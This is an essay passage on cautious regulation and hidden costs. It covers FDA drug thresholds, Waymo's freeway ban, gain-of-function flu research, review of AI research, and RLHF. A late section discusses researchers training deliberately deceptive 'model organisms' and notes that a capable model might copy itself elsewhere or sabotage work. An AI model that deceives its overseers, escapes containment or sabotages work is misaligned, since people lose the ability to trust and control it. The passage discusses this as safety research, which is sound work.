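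Before the thalidomide disaster, congressional committees had held hearings on drug prices, misleading advertising and the poor evidence that many drugs worked. Those hearings probably would not have led to a new law on their own, but after the disaster Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments almost at once and unanimously. The amendments required companies to show that a new drug was effective before selling it. This addressed a different problem, since thalidomide was dangerous but did work as a sedative.

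After the amendments, the average number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from a single compound that nobody had marketed before, fell from 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the cost of complying with the amendments. He estimated that consumers lost far more from the effective drugs they never got than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

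By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the estimated cost of developing a drug had reached $24 million by 1976, at least ten times what it had been in the early 1960s. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade.

The law may not have caused all of the fall in new drugs, because chemists may already have found the easier ones. Other new products, such as new combinations of existing drugs, fell even more steeply, from 298 to 94 a year, and patients may not have missed many of them. Peltzman also mainly compares the loss with wasted spending, so anyone who thinks the amendments prevented a second thalidomide would have to add that to the benefits. Still, he put a number on a loss that no victims spoke up about. His estimate did not settle much of the debate, and an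 essay available from the Cato Institute describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy specialists for studies that tried to work out whether the FDA was too quick to approve drugs or too quick to reject them.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

Chance alone can make a useless drug look effective in a trial. The usual standard allows a useless drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, and the trial must be large enough to give an effective drug a good chance, typically 80 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these figures came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less damage. They asked what the 2.5 percent limit would become if it depended on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a version of the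 analysis under the same title in an economics journal.

The 2015 analysis measures harm to health and leaves money out. If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer its side effects, which Montazerhodjat and Lo put at 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. If it rejects an effective drug, patients go on suffering from the disease. They estimated how bad that is from US health statistics:

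severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

The trial also does harm. If the drug is useless, the participants who take it suffer the side effects for nothing. If it works, every extra participant delays its release to everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a new drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

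| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The deadlier the disease, the more willing the regulator should be to risk approving a useless drug. Of the 25 diseases in the analysis, the 2.5 percent standard was too strict for 20 and too lax for five: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some diseases, the analysis favours more evidence. A conventional trial needs 1,345 patients in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug, and the best trial for prostate cancer needs almost twice as many.

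Montazerhodjat and Lo give equal weight to both kinds of harm, counting a year of disability from a side effect the same as a year of disability from the disease. Their thresholds differ because the harms differ in size, so a strict threshold does not prove bias. To find bias, one has to work backwards from the threshold to the weights that would justify it. By their formula, the conventional trial, with a 2.5 percent significance level and 90 percent power, would be best if a wrongful approval did about three times as much harm per patient as a wrongful rejection. That might be true for a mild disease, but for pancreatic cancer a wrongful rejection does ten times as much harm as a wrongful approval, so the standard overweights wrongful approvals about thirtyfold.

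That figure's reliability depends on the model. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, although the drug they imagine has only a modest effect. A drug that gives people with pancreatic cancer two more months of life would not remove most of the disease's harm. The results also depend heavily on how likely the drug is to work. If the chance is 60 percent, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, while a chance below 50 percent would make the threshold stricter.

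Some statisticians distrust this approach. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes an objection from 1994 that the consequences of stopping a trial or recommending a treatment are so uncertain that putting values on them is "rather speculative". But a regulator who uses 2.5 percent for everything also puts values on the consequences. Those values are harder to see, and nobody has to defend them. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, and perhaps also doctors, companies and others, should propose how heavily to weigh each consequence, with FDA officials making the final decision.

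### Good reasons to be strict

A lenient threshold changes which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and an approved drug earns $2 billion whether or not it works. With a threshold of 2.5 percent, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to earn $50 million, less than the trial costs, so it won't run one. At 27.9 percent it can expect to earn $558 million, so running the trial makes financial sense.

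These numbers are invented, but *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) applies the same kind of reasoning to the FDA, using estimates of trial costs, profits and drug companies' willingness to take risks. Approval rules shape the companies' incentives, which affect the quality of the drugs that get approved. This is a serious problem for the 27.9 percent threshold, which assumes that half of the drugs work. A threshold that lenient might attract enough bad drugs to make the assumption false. The problem should be smaller for rare diseases, where an approved drug earns less, and for companies that fear lawsuits or losing doctors' confidence.

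Public trust is another reason for caution. Patients and most doctors can't test drugs themselves, so an approval is useful only if they trust it. One notorious failure could lead people to refuse other drugs that are safe, and the harm from those refusals belongs in the comparison. But this argument partly depends on the blame asymmetry, because delay would damage trust too if the public could see the deaths it causes as clearly as deaths from side effects.

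The FDA has recently become more open to Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Its January 2026 draft guidance still gives the wrongful-approval rate a central place. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes with some disappointment that the first approach the FDA proposes is to calibrate a trial to that rate. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) adds that companies get more flexibility but must do more to evaluate the design in advance. That trade is sensible given the companies' incentives, because it makes a trial harder to rig without assuming that every new drug is probably bad.

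### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running its driverless cars on freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another driver filmed a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and the video became popular on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

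However, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, and were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers in the same areas would have been in 3.77. By that estimate, its cars were in 82 percent fewer of these crashes, or 841 fewer in total. Anyone can watch the video, but nobody can identify the people who avoided injury because those crashes didn't happen.

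The company produced this figure itself, though it publishes the data so that others can check it. It raised the human rate to allow for the injury crashes, about 32 percent, that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82 percent, and that comparison needed no adjustment.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's city results as reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35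 percent in San Francisco. Waymo itself reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city. The two analyses cover different mileage and may count different crashes, but a gap that wide is a reason not to rely on any exact percentage.

The freeway ban looks like reasonable caution about a specific fault, rather than another case of officials reacting to a video and ignoring the statistics. Waymo's 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, because its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles, so it doesn't show that they are safe on freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May led to an earlier, milder restriction, and that the department found the cars still entering construction zones after the company's corrections. People may be working on foot in a construction closure,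 and the first collision there could be fatal. The ban still allows Waymo to operate on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and the company can get the ban lifted by showing that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely.

Banning driverless cars from all roads would be much harder to justify. Assuming that the average ride is five miles and that passengers would switch to average human drivers, Waymo's rates imply about eight more injury crashes a week. The injured would blame the other driver or bad luck, and would not think to blame the department.

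Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Sataua two reasons for wanting more than Waymo's current record. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past miles may be weak evidence about the current cars. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people before they can expand. The first concern applies to any product that changes quickly, but the second holds machines to a higher standard than people. While passengers wait for machines to meet that standard, human drivers keep crashing at the usual rate. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

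Both sides in the dispute over driverless cars can at least count crashes. Once the cars have driven enough freeway miles, with or without a specialist at the wheel, it should be possible to compare crashes there too, and a regulator who is too cautious will eventually have to explain the figures.

### Who gets the blame in AI research

No such count exists for most AI research. Suppose a safety team publishes a method for finding inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards, and criminals use it. Reporters can find the paper, which lists the researchers and their employer, and ask who let them publish it. Suppose instead that the team keeps the method private, and two years later another company's model fails in a way the method would have caught. Outsiders don't know the method existed, and even the team can't be sure the other company would have used it.

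The lost benefit of an unpublished safety method is even harder to see than that of a delayed drug. Patients know they are ill and may know that a drug is in trials, but nobody is waiting for the safety method in the same way. People who count the deaths that slower AI would cause are in effect trying to make a similar hidden loss visible, but their figures usually concern medicines and wealth and include little about safety methods.

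A reviewer must decide whether to approve the safety project in the worked example, where the expected benefit was twice the expected harm. If the reviewer expects as much credit for a benefit as blame for an equal harm, approving the project serves their own interest as well as everyone else's. If they expect three times as much blame as credit, they will reject it, just as they would if they had set *w* at three. And if the researchers get all the credit for a success, the reviewer gains nothing by approving even a very good project.

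The thalidomide case suggests a partial remedy. People could judge Kelsey's decision because other countries had made the opposite one. AI laboratories often work on similar problems, so a laboratory that withholds a method may later see another group publish a similar one. If reviewers recorded what they withheld and why, the laboratory could then check whether the feared misuse followed and whether anyone found the method useful. The evidence would be incomplete, because nobody may rediscover the most original methods.

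Companies face almost the opposite incentives. They earn money from benefits that customers can see, and they pay for a harm only if someone can trace it to them. The research described in the first section had no safety benefit and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, or 8,000 expected deaths. For the owners of a company worth $100 billion, the same chance of losing the company is an expected loss of $100,000, so the project is profitable if the resulting product earns more than that. The owners would die in the catastrophe too, and may care a great deal about everyone else, but the company's accounts don't include these reasons for caution.

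Harm is easy to trace to its cause when a particular car enters a particular construction site. It is much harder to trace when hundreds of papers and products each make AI slightly more capable, or push rivals to move slightly faster. Each company can say, often correctly, that its contribution was small and that others would have done the same. After human extinction, nobody would be left to trace the cause. The threat of blame can therefore discourage harms that people would survive and investigate, but it does much less to discourage extinction.

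Researchers face pressure in both directions. Publications and citations help their careers, but they could be blamed if somebody misuses their work. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the field. A paper that makes models better at a popular test brings quick credit and has no obvious victims. A paper on how to defeat safeguards may bring credit too, but its author can easily imagine news coverage linking it to an attack.

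Blame can thus make a reviewer too cautious and a company too bold, even when both are honest and would agree on the probabilities. In drug approval these errors partly offset each other, because the company has to persuade a regulator that gets none of the profit. But when an AI laboratory reviews its own research, the reviewer works for the company. That reviewer has more reason to withhold a safety paper that might embarrass the company than to delay a profitable product whose contribution to the overall risk nobody will trace.

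## Gain-of-function virus research: precaution with disputed numbers

Scientists who argued about gain-of-function research on viruses had much less data than regulators, who can count car crashes and estimate how many people die waiting for a drug. The scientists had to weigh the chance that the research would cause a pandemic against the value of a warning about one, without having observed either.

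Gain-of-function research changes a microbe so it can do something new. Most of it is routine. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), biologists use it to study drug resistance, develop vaccines and make viruses that attack cancer cells. The dispute is about a small part of the field, where the altered virus might be both deadly to people and easily spread among them.

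The debate began with H5N1 bird flu, which killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, two laboratories separately made versions that spread more easily between mammals. They hoped to find genetic warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked them to delay publication while it considered whether the details could help somebody make a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work, but it lasted more than eight months.

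The cases for danger and for benefit both depended on several uncertain steps. A disaster would happen only if the virus infected a worker, escaped control and killed many people. Nobody knew whether a virus that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, would also spread between people. For the research to save lives, a wild virus had to show the same warning signs as the lab virus, and officials had to notice them and respond in time. No one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic.

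### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger from accidents by multiplying three quantities:

expected deaths = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

US laboratories handling dangerous microbes reported four infections in high-security facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic ranges from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year.

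Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied those rates to a population of about 7 billion and assumed that the virus would kill between 1 percent of those infected, if it was much weaker than H5N1, and 60 percent, if it was equally deadly. The corrected result is 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article originally gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its inputs. The expected toll is therefore 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

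Most of that 800-fold range comes from the death rate, which nobody could know in advance. The top figure is based on the worst case for spread, infections and deaths together, so it is much less likely than a figure in the middle. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, such as extra precautions in the laboratories concerned, or too low, such as weaker standards in other countries.

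Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 laboratories, started from the same accident reports but reached a very different result. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that an infection from his Rotterdam laboratory would spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years. The table shows his calculation.

| Fouchier's change to the estimate | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
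|---|---|---|
| Counting only virus infections (none reported, so fewer than one) | 4 | Accident reports |
| Counting his 10 workers, when the average US laboratory had 34 | 3.4 | Accident reports |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | Vaccine about 65 percent effective |
| Giving antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Drugs about 80 percent effective |
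| Less virus released by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 | Assumption drawing on drug and vaccine studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| Virus less able to spread than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption |

Together, these changes make the risk about 40 million times smaller. The accident reports account for a factor of only 14, and nearly all the rest depends on how well the precautions work.

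Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed almost every step of Fouchier's estimate. Even with no reported virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent. The factor of 10 was arbitrary, and so was the factor of 100 for quarantine. Drugs and vaccines that worked as hoped would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Many workers in the original accident reports already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier partly counted this protection twice.

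They also pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent dangerous material out of a high-security laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless. Precautions at the laboratory that sends such material do little to protect people in the laboratory that receives it.

The incidents show a weakness in multiplying the effects of safeguards together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Quarantine and drugs both depend on somebody noticing the accident. Suppose one infection in 100 goes unnoticed and has the 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading that Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, while the other 99 never spread. The overall chance of spread is then 0.05 to 0.6 percent, 200 times Fouchier's figure.

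Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, asked what would follow if Fouchier was right about infections but wrong about their spread. Fouchier's figures imply one infection per million laboratory-years. Klotz applied that rate to 30 laboratories, twice the 15 whose US funding was then on hold, working for 10 years:

chance of at least one infection = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(30 × 10) ≈ 0.0003

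He then assumed a 10 percent chance that the infection would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. The result is 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. With 15 laboratories, the total would be 2,100, which is still 14 per laboratory per year.

Klotz said that no ethics board would approve a study that might kill 14 people a year. This comparison leaves out the study's possible benefits. Ethics boards approve trials of harsh cancer treatments that may save more patients than they kill. His result also depends heavily on the 10 percent figure for spread. With Fouchier's highest figure, 0.003 percent, the 4,200 deaths fall to about one.

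In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz had given no reason for the 10 percent figure, that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work, and that the figure of 140 million deaths was inconsistent with past flu pandemics. He also conceded that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone deliberately removing a virus.

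A longer assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific fell between the extremes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that accidents in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. The top of that range, for the whole country, equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's top figure for a single laboratory. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), Klotz used mostly Gryphon's numbers to estimate the chance of a pandemic from one kind of altered bird flu at 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories over ten years. If such a pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would still be about 2,500 deaths.

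### Nobody put a number on the benefit

Supporters mainly expected the research to help health officials look for the warning signs in wild viruses and concentrate on the most dangerous ones, and to help governments decide which vaccines to prepare. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other H5N1 laboratory, argued that the experiments had shown H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and that governments should keep stockpiling vaccines against it.

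Lipsitch and Galvani, in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, replied that the United States had already stockpiled tens of millions of doses while experts were still arguing about whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, so they argued that the experiments had little effect on that policy. They also doubted the warning signs, because the effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and a change that is dangerous in one strain may do nothing in another.

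CDC experts said they had used such signs to decide where to send teams. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that using a sign does not prove it improves decisions. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known signs, so officials relying on it might have looked elsewhere.

Their best argument is that Fouchier's doubt about the risk also reduces the expected benefit. He had said that viruses adapted to ferrets might be less dangerous to people. Suppose, they wrote, that only 25 percent of the altered strains would be deadly and easy to spread among humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but three times out of four, officials who used those strains as a guide would be responding to a virus that is relatively harmless to people.

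The critics went too far in suggesting that this might cancel the benefit. If only one wild strain in 1,000 is dangerous, a strain flagged by a warning that is right one time in four is 250 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. The warning would have to stay that accurate when officials applied it to new strains. The critics doubted that it would, but somebody could have tried to measure it.

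Neither side in this exchange tried to quantify the benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a quantitative risk assessment, but they discussed benefits without figures and wanted to exclude "hypothetical outcomes that could someday lead to unspecified benefits". Fouchier called the benefits substantial but gave no figure. NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) set out categories for both risks and benefits. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) was still proposing how to assess the benefits so that decision-makers could weigh them together with the risks.

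One can estimate how large the benefit would need to be without measuring the actual benefit. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3.3 percent a year. Suppose a laboratory pandemic would be as bad as a natural one, and 30 laboratories do the research. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that these laboratories would add a 0.3 to 3 percent chance of a pandemic each year, so the research would have to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by 9 to 90 percent to offset the added risk. Klotz's assumptions, which include Fouchier's infection rate, imply that a reduction of about 0.01 percent would be enough.

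A list of warning signs is unlikely to prevent even 9 percent of the harm, let alone 90 percent, but it could quite plausibly prevent 0.01 percent. Assuming six laboratories, the required reduction falls from between 9 and 90 percent to between 2 and 18 percent, so a more accurate count of laboratories would have been useful. The required reduction would rise again if a laboratory virus were deadlier than natural flu.

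When only one side has a number, people tend to treat the other side as either zero or large enough to outweigh it. Critics could multiply a small probability by a billion deaths, and "better surveillance" seems minor compared with the result. Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years had the opposite effect, because if the danger is practically zero, any benefit outweighs it and nobody needs to show how large the benefit is.

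Counting only accidents would have understated the harm of this research as well as its benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate the risk of accidents from past records, but they had no similar data on theft or on somebody recreating a virus from a published paper, so they asked for experts to assess these dangers separately. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's accident estimate to include deliberate misuse, because Gryphon had judged the two about equally serious.

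Lipsitch and Galvani thought that supporters should have to quantify the risk and show why it could be ignored. That is reasonable to ask of people who know their own laboratories best and want to expose everyone else to the danger, though Fouchier's calculation shows why an independent assessor should check the answer. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani also held that risky experiments need benefits that safer research cannot provide, a condition they took from the Nuremberg Code on medical research. This condition doesn't give harm extra weight. If spending the same money on better vaccines would save as many lives without the danger, weighing harms and benefits equally also favours the vaccines.

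Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, concluded that the pandemic supported some arguments on both sides of the gain-of-function debate and cast doubt on others. The pandemic showed how badly a new virus could hurt the world, which makes it more important both to prevent a lab escape and to get useful warnings from the research.

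### From a pause to a ban on funding

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments reasonably expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) describes the review that was meant to follow, which would assess risks and benefits and produce a new funding policy. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and noted that it affected 18 of more than 250 active flu and coronavirus projects funded by the National Institutes of Health.

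The pause was one of the more defensible precautions, because an escaped virus or a published method is hard to take back and the review gave officials a chance to learn something while they waited. Opponents worried about damage to laboratories and careers. That damage was real, but it was small compared with even the lower estimates of the risk.

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced versions of pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, news emerged in January 2019 that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public or describing how it had reached its decision. Outsiders could not check whether officials had overrated the benefits or the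 risks.

A 2024 policy combined this oversight with older rules for research that people could misuse. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a stricter policy. The United States Government (2026) published that policy on July 20, 2026.

The policy bans federal funding for research on biological agents that is intended to achieve, does achieve or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct agent. The earlier rules relied more on lists of agents. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that receive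 federal money must report any research of this kind that they do with other funds.

The policy's opening paragraph says that in some "clear cases" the potential benefits of research do not outweigh its risks. A footnote to the definition of the banned class adds that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. The policy gives no method for weighing them, and the footnote does not mention surveillance. It is also unclear whether a large enough benefit takes a project out of the banned class or whether the government considers the weighing already done.

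Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes go to a new independent review body, along with a full assessment of risks and benefits. The body must confirm that the work is not in the banned class. A faster review is available in emergencies or for national security if the potential benefits exceed the risks.

Enforcement is more lopsided than the footnote. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not dangerous, but the policy sets up no similar audit of harmless projects that researchers or reviewers stopped. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years, while nobody is penalised for stopping a useful project. As with drug approval, the people deciding therefore have a personal reason to err on the side of caution. The review body must publish yearly reports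 on its recommendations, which could help outsiders find excessive caution if they are detailed enough.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that by August, even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make the rules harder to understand. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Lipsitch thought the policy might be either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

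The projects already paused give some support to these worries. Huxiu reports that agencies had paused about 40 projects in 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, and would keep them paused while writing detailed guidance. Tuberculosis is a serious disease, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation for a fast-spreading new flu is not a reason to stop that work. Banning a whole class of research is consistent with weighing harms and benefits equally if nearly everything in the class does more harm than good. If the class is too broad, the ban is overcautious even when officials apply it correctly.

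### AI models that researchers train to misbehave

AI researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, for example by deceiving its users, so that they can study how the behaviour arises and whether safety training removes it. They call such systems model organisms, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Like the flu experiments, this research creates a version of the danger in order to defend against it. But the two kinds of experiment differ in ways that mostly favour the AI work, at least for now.

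A virus copies itself in anybody it infects, so a single accident can be enough to start an outbreak. A small deceptive model does nothing until somebody runs it, and few people would have a reason to run one that is weaker than models already available to the public. For such a model, the equivalent of the 5 to 60 percent chance of worldwide spread is close to zero. It would be much higher for a very capable model with access to a company's own computers, because that model might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage other work. The case for strict containment therefore grows with the model's ability and access. A rule that treated every deliberately deceptive model alike would be too broad, as would a rule that treated tuberculosis like pandemic flu.

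Other people's actions matter more in AI than in virus research. By Fouchier's account, just over a handful of laboratories worked on making bird flu spread through the air, so stopping them would have removed most of that particular danger. If researchers stopped experimenting with deceptive models, companies would still train ever more capable systems for profit, and some of those systems may learn to deceive without anybody intending it. Fouchier made a similar point about nature, which he thought far more likely than a laboratory to produce the next pandemic. A large danger from elsewhere makes research that reduces it more valuable, though it doesn't excuse adding to the danger.

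The AI experiments are also harder to replace than the virus experiments. Governments could stockpile flu vaccines and improve vaccine manufacturing without making a more transmissible virus. But a team that has built a deception detector needs to test it on a model known to deceive. If the team tests only ordinary models and finds nothing, it cannot tell whether the models are honest or the detector does not work.

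The ferret problem also applies to AI research. A model trained to deceive may work differently inside from one that learned to deceive by accident, so a detector that catches the first may miss the second. In the flu case, the same uncertainty reduced both the danger and the benefit. AI researchers can separate the two more easily, because the danger depends largely on how capable the model is, while the value of the experiment depends on how closely the model's deception resembles deception learned by accident. They can often start with a weak model and move to a stronger one only when a weak one isn't enough to answer the question.

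A ban on federal funding can stop much of the virus research in the United States because universities depend on federal grants. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar ban in AI would mainly stop academics from studying deceptive models. The companies could continue both those experiments and the commercial training that makes the experiments necessary.

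## Training from human feedback: did a safety method speed up the race?

Critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) think it has already begun to cause harm, whereas the flu researchers argued about a disaster that had not happened. Safety researchers developed RLHF, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The chatbot's success from late 2022 drew other companies into a race that may have left everyone less time to prepare for dangerous AI. As in the flu dispute, both sides have quantified the harm, but here one of the method's inventors has also estimated how the harm from safety research compares with its benefit.

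### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to help. If someone types a question, the model may continue with four more questions, because text on the internet often does. RLHF changes this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This step on its own is called supervised fine-tuning.
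2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.
3. The language model practises on further requests. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 2, the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

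chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. In step 3, the language model learns to maximise

score − β × (distance from the step 1 model)

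The distance measures how much the model's choice of words has changed since step 1, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Comparing two answers is quicker than writing a good one, and the reward model can score far more answers than people could read. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of models trained this way. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, they were much better than GPT-3 at doing what users wanted, more truthful, and less toxic. ChatGPT followed in November.

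### Why safety researchers developed it

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they judged good. A rival approach was to write down human values as a mathematical formula, which nobody knew how to do.

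Christiano expected the simple version to run into trouble, because people can misjudge consequences and a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. Researchers had ideas for dealing with these problems, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer so that a person can judge it more easily. But these ideas also required a model to learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most of the researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that it could be done, so that people would take an interest in the harder problems.

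In 2023 he published a defence of this work, arguing that it is hard to persuade anyone to fix the failures of RLHF if nobody has built it or seen it fail. He also argued that debate and similar schemes need many of the same components, and that safety researchers who avoid everything that makes AI useful will not learn how to turn their ideas into working systems.

Christiano thought the harm was small. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

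He also answered the objection that RLHF hides problems by training models not to do anything that looks bad. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes it easier to create realistic cases in which a model misleads its overseers. He accepted that if the whole approach of learning from human evaluations could never work, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would be imaginary.

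### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting Google and Microsoft against each other and raising OpenAI's value. Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer app.

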